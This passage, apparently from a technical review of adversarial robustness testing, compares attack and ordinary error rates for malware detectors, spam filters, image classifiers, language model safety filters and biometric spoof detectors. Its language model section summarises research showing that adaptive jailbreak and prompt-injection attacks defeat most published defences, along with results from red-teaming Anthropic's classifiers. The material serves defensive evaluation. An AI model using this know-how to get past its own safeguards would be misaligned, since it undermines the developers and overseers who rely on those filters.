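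Retraining on altered features made detectors perform worse on ordinary files. Hidost, for example, detected noticeably less malware at false alarm rates below 1%, and operators often need rates that low.

The detectors retrained on real altered files stopped at least 96% of attacks of the kind used in training, but most of them stopped none of the attacks from MalGAN, a neural network that chooses content to add to a file. Similarly, several defences for image classifiers seemed strong until researchers tailored attacks to them. The detectors retrained with conserved features held fixed stopped every MalGAN attack. That test changed only the files' features, not the files themselves, though Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could make the same additions in a real file.

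### Recent spam filters

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested six neural networks. Their accuracy on ordinary emails from the Enron collection was:

| Filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 99.08% |
| Convolutional network | 98.90% |
| LSTM | 98.56% |
| Dense network | 98.40% |
| DistilBERT | 97.61% |
| Transformer | 97.17% |

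An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads words in order and keeps a running memory of them. Attention lets a network give some words more weight than others.

In one set of attacks, Hotoğlu and colleagues used an LSTM filter to pick out the words that mattered most, then altered those words. The LSTM's accuracy fell the most. The transformer, which was the least accurate filter on ordinary mail, was more robust to word changes than both the LSTM and the dense network. But the attack was tailored to the LSTM and not adapted to the other filters, so it may exaggerate the LSTM's weakness. When the researchers chose words in two other ways, the LSTM with attention was the most robust filter, and it was also the most accurate on ordinary mail. Under those attacks, the transformer was among the filters most affected by altered spelling. A fair ranking would require an attack tailored to each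 filter.

Language models seem to do better in *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of spam in text messages. LLAMA2, for example, was 94.9% accurate on the original spam and between 96.4% and 98.2% accurate on altered versions. *SpaLLM-Guard* counts a model as robust if its accuracy doesn't fall below the original level. But if altering a message makes it easier to catch, a spammer will send the original instead. The true attack success rate is therefore at least 5.1%, the share of spam that LLAMA2 missed without alteration, and could be much higher under an effective attack.

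### A current Windows malware detector

Some evaluators now run feature-space and real-file tests separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a contest for Android malware detectors with a track for each. To qualify for the feature-space track, a detector must have a false alarm rate of at most 1%. The organisers then measure detection after 0, 25, 50 and 100 feature changes. In the real-file track, they alter real apps without using knowledge of the detector.

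In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) ran both kinds of test on nine versions of AdvDA, a Windows malware detector. AdvDA turns each program into an image and updates itself monthly with 500 newly labelled files, because malware changes quickly. In their 2024 data, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. They trained each version on older malware plus one month's new files, and tested it on the following month's files.

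The feature-space attack makes small changes throughout the image, using full knowledge of the network. The real-file attack, MalGuise, alters the program without changing what it does, using only the detector's score. The table gives average results for the undefended detector and three retrained versions. The first version was retrained using small changes to the images of both older and newer files, and its results are for attacks of the same size.

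| Version | Detection of ordinary malware | Feature-space attacks that succeed | Real-file attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | baseline | 100% | 13% |
| Retrained on altered images | within 8 points of baseline | 2–5% | no consistent improvement |
| Retrained on altered new files | within 4 points of baseline | 100% | 5% |
| Retrained on altered old and new files | 32–44 points lower | 100% | 3% |

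Results against one attack do not predict results against the other, since training against one left the detector about as exposed to the other as before. Against the undefended detector, the feature-space attack's 100% success rate greatly overstates the risk from MalGuise, which succeeded 13% of the time. This gap has more than one possible cause, because the two attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they can change. MalGuise can be a strong attack, since it succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes.

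The attack success rate in the last column covers only malware that the detector catches before the attacker alters it. To compare the versions fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine detected. The last column therefore doesn't reflect how much ordinary malware a version misses, so the version in the last row may be less safe against real files than it looks.

Suppose the undefended detector catches 90% of ordinary malware, and the measured success rates apply to all the malware each version detects. After the real-file attack, the undefended detector catches 0.90 × 0.87, or about 78%, of all malware. The version retrained on both old and new files catches at most 0.58 × 0.97, or about 56%. The version retrained only on new files catches at least 0.86 × 0.95, or about 82%.

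## Image classifier defences and language model safety filters

Malware detectors that Tong and colleagues retrained on one attack often failed against another. Image classifiers have the same weakness. In several cases, researchers re-tested a published defence and found it weaker than the simpler method it was meant to improve. Tests of language model filters have since given similar results, though one deployed filter has resisted attacks better than most.

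### Three kinds of accuracy

An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would hardly notice the change. Researchers usually cap the change at some number *ε*, often 8/255, which means the attacker may change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

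Let *f(x)* be the classifier's label for picture *x*, and let *y* be the correct label. Three different numbers can then be called the classifier's accuracy:

- ordinary accuracy = Pr[ *f(x)* = *y* ];
- accuracy under a fixed attack *a* = Pr[ *f(a(x))* = *y* ];
- robust accuracy = Pr[ *f(x′)* = *y* for every *x′* within *ε* of *x* ].

Testers can't try every *x′*, so they search for one that fools the classifier. If they search poorly, they miss inputs that would fool it and report a robust accuracy that is too high. Robust accuracy is thus the counterpart of *S\**, the best attack's success rate, which a test can only underestimate.

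Most searches follow the gradient, a calculation of how the classifier's scores would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

### Eighteen ordinary models

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 models that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The strongest attacks fooled every model nearly 100% of the time, so the researchers ranked the models by how large a change to the image each attack needed.

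AlexNet, from 2012, labels 56.9% of photographs correctly and was the hardest to fool. NASNet, from 2017, is the most accurate at 82.7% but needed a much smaller change. For six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, including these two, Su and colleagues fitted the formula

size of change = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate).

The size is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives a size of about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, and each halving of the error rate lowers the size by about 0.02.

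The model with the lower measured error on ordinary inputs was also the less resistant to attack. This difference in resistance matters only if something limits the attacker to small changes, because large changes fool both models.

Low accuracy alone did not protect a model. The small network MobileNet-0.50-160 was only 59.1% accurate and was still among the easiest to fool. Within three families of similar networks, deeper versions were slightly harder to fool by this measure and usually more accurate. A network's design therefore mattered more than its accuracy alone.

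Results for the same 18 models also depended heavily on the attack. A quick attack that calculates the gradient only once produced a chosen wrong label less than 3% of the time, on models that stronger attacks fooled almost every time. In another test, which counted an attack as successful only if the model strongly preferred the wrong label, success against MobileNet-0.50-160 fell almost to zero. Su and colleagues explain that networks' label scores are on different scales, so the same required margin is harder to reach on some networks than on others. Ranking the models by this success rate would have placed MobileNet-0.50-160, one of the weakest, among the most secure.

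### Defences that only obstructed the test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. One of these, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a short string of ones and zeros. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show which changes would help the attacker. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but a search that follows the gradient can't find them.

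Athalye and colleagues used searches that did not depend on the broken gradient, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The table gives accuracy under attack for some of these defences. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

| Defence | Pictures | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
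| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the picture | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Used alone, it was one of the two defences whose claims held up, with 47% to 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

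Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy from about 50% to 80%, but in the re-test it lowered accuracy to 30%. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined version was trained against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

In the original results, adversarial examples made for a different model cut the combined version's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defence cut it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the better-informed attack must have been failing for a reason other than the strength of the defence.

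### Re-tests of defences that had faced "adaptive" attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests that their designers called adaptive. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and found all thirteen substantially less robust than claimed. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

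The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The attacker can change an image by at most about 8/255, or 0.01 for the diverse ensemble.

| Defence | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
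| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% |

Three of these defences did worse than adversarial training alone: ME-Net, the asymmetrical version and k-Winners Take All. ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture, fell from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone exceeds 40% on the same type of network. The asymmetrical version trains a separate detector for each category, and k-Winners Take All keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. An engineer who trusted the original tests and added any of the three would have made the classifier easier to fool.

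The diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree in their second choices, is probably a fourth case. Its designers reported 30.4% accuracy under attack at a cap of 0.02, compared with 27.8% for an adversarially trained model. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0% at a cap of 0.01, and because a looser cap can only help the attacker, it would also be 0% at 0.02.

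The attacks on the ensemble also show how much a result depends on the tester's persistence. Adjusting one setting of the standard attack cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running it for longer cut accuracy to 10%, and repeating it gave 7%. A different kind of attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% when repeated. A tester could have stopped at any of these figures and reported it as the ensemble's robustness.

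Mixup inference, which blends the input with other pictures before labelling it, lost most of its benefit in the re-test. The model was 43.9% accurate with the defence and 42.5% without it.

These reversals differ from the one between AlexNet and NASNet. Every figure for the defences measures accuracy under attack, not ordinary accuracy, so the defences' order changed between a weaker attack and a stronger one.

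A shared benchmark makes it harder for designers to make a defence look good by testing it against a weak attack. *RobustBench* scores models with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, only some of which use the model's internal workings. Its organisers restrict the kinds of models they accept. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, since designers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* gives 71.1% as the leading score for CIFAR-10 with pixel changes capped at 8/255, for a model that Peng and colleagues published in 2023. CodeSOTA lists only three models, so an unlisted one may score higher. Robustness has improved since 2018, but small changes still fool the Peng model on more than a quarter of pictures.

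### What "zero effort" means for a language model

A language model filter checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. Designers of these filters are concerned with two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, users try to get help that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

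These cases correspond only roughly to those in biometrics.

| | Biometric matcher | Language model filter |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine use | A user's own finger | A harmless request |
| Zero-effort attack | A stranger's own finger | A harmful request in plain words |
| Fixed attack | A printed photograph of the victim | A prompt that worked on an earlier model |
| Adaptive attack | A photograph adjusted to the matcher's responses | A prompt developed against this filter |

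Testing a language model's safety filter with plain requests or old prompts gives a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate, as the false accept rate (FAR) does for a matcher. The rate at which the filter refuses harmless requests corresponds to the matcher's false reject rate (FRR).

The analogy with biometrics fails because a language model test has no equivalent of random impostors, who aren't trying to fool the system. A person who asks for weapon instructions normally wants them, so a collection of harmful prompts is already an attack, like the held-out spam in a test of a spam filter. If adaptive attackers succeed far more often than those prompts do, the prompts were a weak attack, whereas a similar gap in biometrics could mean that nobody in the first test was attacking.

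Unlike a FAR, a success rate on a prompt collection also doesn't predict everyday risk, because the prompts don't represent any population of users. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that these collections contain prompts that worked on earlier models, and that designers often use examples of known attacks when building their defences. A filter may therefore do well because its designers have already seen prompts like those in the test.

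### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Under adaptive attack, the rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve.

Three of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, and adaptive attacks beat them 95% to 99% of the time. Three others train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks on one of these, MetaSecAlign, originally had a reported success rate of 2%, but succeeded 96% of the time in the re-test. Attacks on the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, succeeded every time. Four defences are separate filters, and the last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the target, MELON let through 76% of attacks from a program designed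 without information about the check and 95% from one that had it.

The table covers seven defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's own template. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the model completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
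|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The fixed attack greatly understates the risk, but it ranks these defences mostly correctly. Only three of the 21 pairs swap order between the two tests, all by small margins. PIGuard is safest in both, but the model completes only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no defence. PIGuard may resist attacks partly because it blocks so much, like the old face matcher that rejected 45% of genuine users.

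With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so the testers learned nothing from it about how well the defences worked. The adaptive attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

With two other models, one pair of defences changed order between the two attacks. Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, did slightly better than Model Armor against the fixed attack but clearly worse against the adaptive one.

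| Model | Fixed attack: Spotlighting, Model Armor | Adaptive attack: Spotlighting, Model Armor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28%, 33% | 99%, 82% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 1%, 4% | 99%, 82% |

The attacks covered only 80 cases, so Spotlighting's lead under the fixed attack is two to four cases and may be chance. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting resisted the adaptive attack better than Model Armor did. Nasr and colleagues say they did not set out to rank defences. These results are better evidence that the fixed attack can miss a large difference between defences than they are that Model Armor is safer.

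The program that attacked these seven defences could make up to 800 attempts per case, with another language model suggesting changes after each round. This limit was generous but within reach of a determined attacker, and the program rarely needed that many attempts. Half of its successes came within 13 attempts against undefended Gemini and within 46 against PIGuard. When attacking the filters, the program could also see their confidence scores, which a real service might hide.

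Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both the contestants and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Among the individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. The contestants did better partly because many people worked on each case, while the program had only one run.

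### A deployed filter that held up better

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attack by outside testers who knew the system's design. But that version refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for practical use.

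In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions with much lower refusal rates. Testers looked for one strategy that would work on eight questions about such weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
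|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks requests and replies separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Checks each reply together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Sends suspicious exchanges to a second, stronger check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. They found no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

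The final system has the lowest rate, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence that it is safer than the two systems above it in the table. If its true rate were 8.8 per million, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, although testers learn as they go. The questions, the payments and the protected models also varied between systems.

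Anthropic measured the refusal rate in December 2025 by running the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see what it would have refused. The rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, includes harmful requests that the system was right to refuse, so the share of traffic refused by mistake can't be higher. Mistaken refusals may still affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the component that reads the model's internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

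A jailbreak must also leave the model able to give a useful answer, just as altered malware must still work. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks on the older kind of filter reduced the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Both attacks would look fully successful if we counted only whether replies were blocked.

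The result here also depended on the strength of the testers. For the third system in the table, testers in the paid programme found no strategy that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic's rate of five vulnerabilities per million attempts is not comparable with the 90% success rates that Nasr and colleagues report, because Anthropic measured success per attempt, while they measured the share of cases eventually broken after as many as 800 attempts. In their contest, only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON on one version of Gemini, but contestants still beat every challenge.

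Researchers also disagree about whether slowing an attacker down counts as security. Athalye and colleagues argue that a classifier is no more robust if fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument about a few days of computing time. This is reasonable when attackers can copy the classifier and study it in private. But Anthropic's testers had to send their attempts to a service whose operator can watch for attacks and close accounts, so 30 hours of work gives the operator a chance to respond. Once somebody finds a working strategy, the delay no longer protects the service, because others can reuse the strategy without repeating the search.

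## Reporting attack error beside ordinary error

Anthropic measured attack success differently from Nasr and colleagues, so their results can't be compared. Biometric testers have faced this problem for longer and have developed standard measures. A useful report gives the false reject rate (FRR), the false accept rate (FAR) and, for each type of attack, the acceptance rate. All of these should use one threshold, which the tester fixes before looking at the test data.

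### One threshold for every error rate

This invented system scores each attempt from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | FRR | FAR | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 2% | 60% |
| 60 | 6% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 70 | 15% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 75 | 22% | 0% | 22% |

Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014), in *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks*, criticise two common ways of reporting such results. In the first, the tester sets one threshold to separate genuine users from strangers and another to separate genuine users from fakes. Here the equal error rates (EERs) are 2% at a threshold of 50 and 22% at a threshold of 75. But the system can use only one threshold at a time. At 50 it accepts 60% of fakes, and at 75 it rejects 22% of genuine users. The separate EERs for handwriting forgeries in Ballard and colleagues' study have the same drawback.

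In the second method, the tester sets the threshold using only genuine users and strangers, then counts the fakes that the system accepts at that threshold. The system would accept 60% of them, which is accurate for an operator who ignores fakes when setting the threshold. An operator who expected fakes would probably choose a stricter threshold, so Chingovska and colleagues argue that fakes should influence that choice.

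They also recommend choosing the threshold on development data that comes from different people than the test data. A tester who picks the best threshold after seeing the test results uses information that no operator will have.

### Measures for a detector and for a whole system

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, has separate measures for a fake detector and for the system around it. Two of them describe the detector alone:

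- the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one type that the detector classifies as real;
- the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real samples that the detector classifies as fake.

The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes of one type that the whole system accepts as the victim. Older papers use a similar measure, the impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR).

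A low APCER does not guarantee a low IAPAR. In a hypothetical test, a laboratory presents 200 printed photographs and 200 silicone masks to a face recognition system.

| | Photographs | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies as real | 4 (2%) | 40 (20%) |
| System accepts if detector and matcher must both approve | 4 (2%) | 10 (5%) |
| System accepts if it adds their scores | 34 (17%) | 12 (6%) |

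The first row gives the APCERs, and the other two give the IAPARs of two possible systems. If both the detector and the matcher must approve, the system can't accept more fakes than the detector misses. It accepts fewer masks because most of them don't resemble the victim closely enough for the matcher.

If the system adds the scores, an excellent match can outweigh a poor score from the detector. A good photograph matches the victim almost perfectly, so 30 photographs that the detector alone would have rejected now get through. Photographs are the main danger to this system, although the detector's results alone would point to masks.

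Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, likewise argue that testing a matcher and a detector separately guarantees nothing about how they perform together. They cite earlier work in which the detector that scored best on its own did not always protect the matcher best.

When both programs must approve and their errors are independent within each group of attempts, the IAPAR is the APCER times the share of fakes that the matcher accepts, as in the earlier example with FaceNet. A tester can calculate the system's other two rates in a similar way. Let *m* and *d* be the shares of genuine attempts that the matcher and the detector reject. Then

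system FRR = *m* + *d* − *md*

system FAR = (1 − *d*) × matcher's FAR

Suppose the matcher rejects 3% of genuine users, accepts 1% of strangers and accepts 90% of fakes. The detector rejects 1% of real samples and misses 4% of fakes. The system then has an FRR of 3.97%, a FAR of 0.99% and an IAPAR of 3.6%. These calculations don't apply to a system that adds the matcher's and detector's scores together, so a tester has to measure that system as a whole.

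### A weighted false accept rate

To choose a threshold, an operator has to decide how much fakes matter compared with ordinary impostors. Chingovska and colleagues combine the two in a weighted false accept rate:

FAR_ω = *ω* × (share of fakes accepted) + (1 − *ω*) × FAR.

The weight *ω* can stand for the expected share of fakes among impostor attempts, like *p* in the earlier comparison of systems A and B. It can also express how much worse it is to admit a fake. A second weight, *β*, sets the importance of wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. On the development data, the tester chooses the threshold that minimises

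| *β* × FAR_ω − (1 − *β*) × FRR |.

At that threshold, the tester then measures the weighted error on the test data:

WER = *β* × FAR_ω + (1 − *β*) × FRR.

The Expected Performance and Spoofability Curve plots this error for every *ω* from 0 to 1, with *β* held constant, or for every *β* with *ω* held constant. For the invented system at the start of this section, with *β* = 0.5 and the same error rates in the development and test data, four points on the curve are:

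| *ω* | Threshold chosen | Weighted error | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 60 | 7.2% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 15.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 75 | 22.0% | 22% |

As the expected share of fakes rises, the operator tightens the threshold and rejects more genuine users. Adding a second system's curve would show which system does better at each value of *ω*.

The rule balances the two kinds of error, which does not necessarily minimise their average. At *ω* = 0.5, a threshold of 60 would give a weighted error of 13.1%, compared with 15.0% at the rule's threshold.

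If a tester pools all the impostor attempts in a dataset instead of choosing *ω*, the dataset's makeup determines it. With *N* people and *M* samples each, comparing every sample with everybody else's template gives *N*(*N* − 1)*M* ordinary impostor attempts. One fake for each genuine sample adds only *NM* attacks, so fakes make up 1/*N* of the total. That is 2% for 50 people and 0.2% for 500, although the number of people in a dataset is unrelated to how often criminals use fakes.

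Chingovska and colleagues accept that nobody can know what share of fakes to expect while developing a system. They expect few at a supervised airport gate and more on a phone that a thief can take home. Plotting results across the whole range of shares lets each operator find the ones that apply to their setting.

### Costs and equal error rates for two programs

*t-DCF* (2018) took a similar approach in speaker verification, which checks a claimed identity by voice. It introduced a tandem detection cost function, which gives one cost for a matcher and a fake detector working in sequence. The function multiplies each of the system's three error rates by an assumed frequency and an assumed cost, then adds the results.

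*t-DCF* applied this cost to the ten best detectors from each of two competitions, held in 2015 and 2017, and compared the result with ranking by EER. Some detectors ranked differently under the two measures, but the 2017 winner stayed first. One detector from 2015 had the lowest cost at all three assumed attack shares, 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

Lowering the assumed share of attacks can raise the cost, as *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) found when comparing shares of 1% and 5%. An imperfect detector sometimes rejects genuine users, and when attacks are rare, it stops few attacks to offset those mistakes. If there were no attacks, an operator would do best without a detector.

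The tandem cost requires separate scores from the matcher and the detector. *a-DCF* (2024) proposed a version for any system that gives a single final score:

a-DCF = *α* × FRR + (1 − *γ*) × FAR + *γ* × (share of fakes accepted).

The weights *α* and *γ* come from the assumed frequencies and costs. They are scaled so that a system that accepts everyone has a cost of 1.

Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledge that such frequencies and costs can be hard to choose and may feel arbitrary. Their tandem equal error rate (t-EER) needs no costs. Two programs have two thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds make the FRR equal to the overall rate of wrong acceptance, which still depends on the share of fakes. They therefore look for the pair at which the FRR, the FAR and the acceptance rate for fakes are all equal, and call that shared rate the concurrent t-EER.

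If the system accepts 4% of strangers and 4% of fakes, it accepts 4% of any mixture of the two, so the assumed share of fakes no longer matters. But an operator may not consider all three errors equally bad. A bank might prefer to reject 6% of genuine callers if that meant accepting only 1% of fakes, and the concurrent t-EER doesn't show whether the system could do that.

### How the order changed in ASVspoof 5

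ASVspoof is a series of public competitions for detecting fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth competition, which had one track for detectors alone and another for complete speaker verification systems. In the second track's scenario, an attacker feeds artificial speech into a telephone line. That track's test data contained about 101,000 genuine recordings and 396,000 fakes, made by 16 methods.

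The main measure for complete systems was the a-DCF. Wang and colleagues assumed that 94.05% of attempts are genuine, 0.95% come from ordinary impostors and 5% are fakes, and that a wrong acceptance costs ten times as much as a wrong rejection. This gives *α* = 1.58 and *γ* = 0.84. A system with an FRR of 4%, a FAR of 1% and a 5% acceptance rate for fakes would therefore have a cost of

1.58 × 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.01 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.107.

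Raising the FAR from 1% to 5% would add only 0.006, about as much as raising the FRR by 0.4 percentage points. A system could therefore score well even if it were mediocre at keeping out ordinary impostors.

The table shows the seven best entries that could use outside training data. Lower is better on all three measures.

| Entry | a-DCF | t-DCF | t-EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 0.0756 | not given | not given |
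| T39 | 0.1156 | 0.4584 | 4.32% |
| T36 | 0.1203 | 0.4291 | 4.54% |
| T06 | 0.1295 | 0.4372 | 5.43% |
| T29 | 0.1410 | 0.4690 | 5.48% |
| T23 | 0.1492 | 0.4075 | 4.63% |
| Unnamed | 0.1797 | 0.5430 | 8.39% |

T23 ranks sixth on a-DCF but has the best t-DCF. Of the 15 pairs among the six entries with all three scores, six change order between a-DCF and t-DCF, and two change order between a-DCF and t-EER. T45, the winner, submitted only its final scores, so its rank on the other measures is unknown.

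The change probably occurred because the t-DCF measured each team's detector combined with the organisers' matcher, while the a-DCF measured the team's complete system. T23 may therefore have had the best detector of the six but a weaker matcher, or a weaker way of combining the two. A bank that already had a matcher like the organisers' might want T23's detector, while a bank buying a complete system would do better with T45.

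The ranking also depends on the metric among teams that could use only the official training data. T24 beat T47 on a-DCF, 0.2954 to 0.3173, but lost on t-EER, 9.58% to 7.49%.

All three measures include fakes, so these are not rank reversals between zero-effort error and attack error. Checking for such a reversal would require each entry's FAR, which Wang and colleagues don't give.

### When the threshold comes from the answers

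The a-DCF scores above use the threshold that gives each system its lowest cost on the test data. The detector track also reports the cost at a threshold calculated in advance from the assumed attack share and costs. The track's cost is 1.90 × FRR plus the share of fakes accepted.

| Entry | Cost at the best threshold | Cost at the advance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| T45 | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T36 | 0.094 | 1.000 |
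| T27 | 0.094 | 0.138 |
| T13 | 0.130 | 0.142 |

At the threshold set in advance, the two leading detectors accept every recording, real or fake. Wang and colleagues explain that the top teams had mapped their scores to the range from 0 to 1, while the threshold, about −0.64, was based on a different scale. The rules encouraged teams to use that scale but did not require it.

This is little evidence of how well T45 can tell real speech from fake, because its developers could convert the scores to the right scale without changing their order. But a buyer who installed the winning detector with the threshold set in advance would have had no protection, and the main ranking did not show this.

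### One score for sixteen attacks

A pooled score can hide a weakness to one kind of fake. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports results by attack for a system whose pooled a-DCFs match those of T45. With outside training data, the system's pooled a-DCF was 0.0756, but its a-DCFs against individual attacks ranged from 0.0371 to 0.1974. With only the official training data, its pooled a-DCF was 0.2814 and its worst was 0.6304. The worst result in both cases was against YourTTS, a ready-made speech synthesiser.

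Detectors have improved a lot since then. T45's detector had an EER of 2.59% in 2024. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a commercial detector, reports 0.14% on the same test and lists four other commercial detectors at 0.38% to 0.79%. Complete systems may still struggle with some attacks. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) found that its system's scores for several kinds of fake overlapped with those for genuine users or ordinary impostors. One kind came from an older synthesiser, MaryTTS, and six used filters designed to fool detectors or matchers.

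Even with those filters, ASVspoof 5 tested each entry against fixed attacks rather than adaptive attackers. The people who made the fakes could tune their methods by querying stand-in matchers and detectors, but they did not tune them against the competing systems. The attacks were stronger than an untuned synthesiser would produce, but the EER of 0.14% applies only to those 16 attacks.

### The objection to a fixed share of attacks

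Using a weighted score means assuming that the mix of attacks stays the same whatever the system's weaknesses. But attackers switch to whichever attacks work, as in the comparison of systems A and B. If YourTTS works best against a voice system, its share of the fakes will rise from one in sixteen towards all of them, and the system's average over sixteen attacks will be of little use.

Plotting the error for every *ω* addresses only part of this objection. The share of impostors who use fakes varies, but the tester's mix of fake types stays fixed. Even at *ω* = 1, where every impostor uses a fake, the curve shows an average over the types of fake in the dataset. The concurrent t-EER has the same limitation.

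Reporting a separate figure for each attack avoids the problem because a mix of attacks can't succeed more often than the most successful attack in it. If a system accepts 1% of strangers, 3% of replayed recordings and 12% of cloned voices at its threshold, it accepts at most 12% of any mix of them. If one system has lower rates than another on every attack at the same FRR, it is safer under every mix of those attacks, so the buyer doesn't need to choose weights. When each system does better on some attacks, the buyer can see which ones and judge which attacks the likely attackers could carry out.

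The worst figure can mislead on its own. It may come from an attack that costs thousands of dollars per victim, like Bhattacharjee and colleagues' silicone masks, while a cheap attack does more damage in practice. It also tends to be too high when testers try few samples of each attack. If a system accepts 5% of each of 16 kinds of fake in the long run, and a tester tries 100 of each, the highest of the 16 measured rates will average about 9% by chance alone. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and the cost of each attack beside its success rate.

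An operator still has to choose a threshold, which requires judging how much a wrong rejection matters compared with a successful attack. A weighted sum of the error rates is useful for this internal decision, but it is less useful in a published comparison that omits the separate rates, because readers who disagree with the weights can't apply their own.

### Limits for phones and login devices

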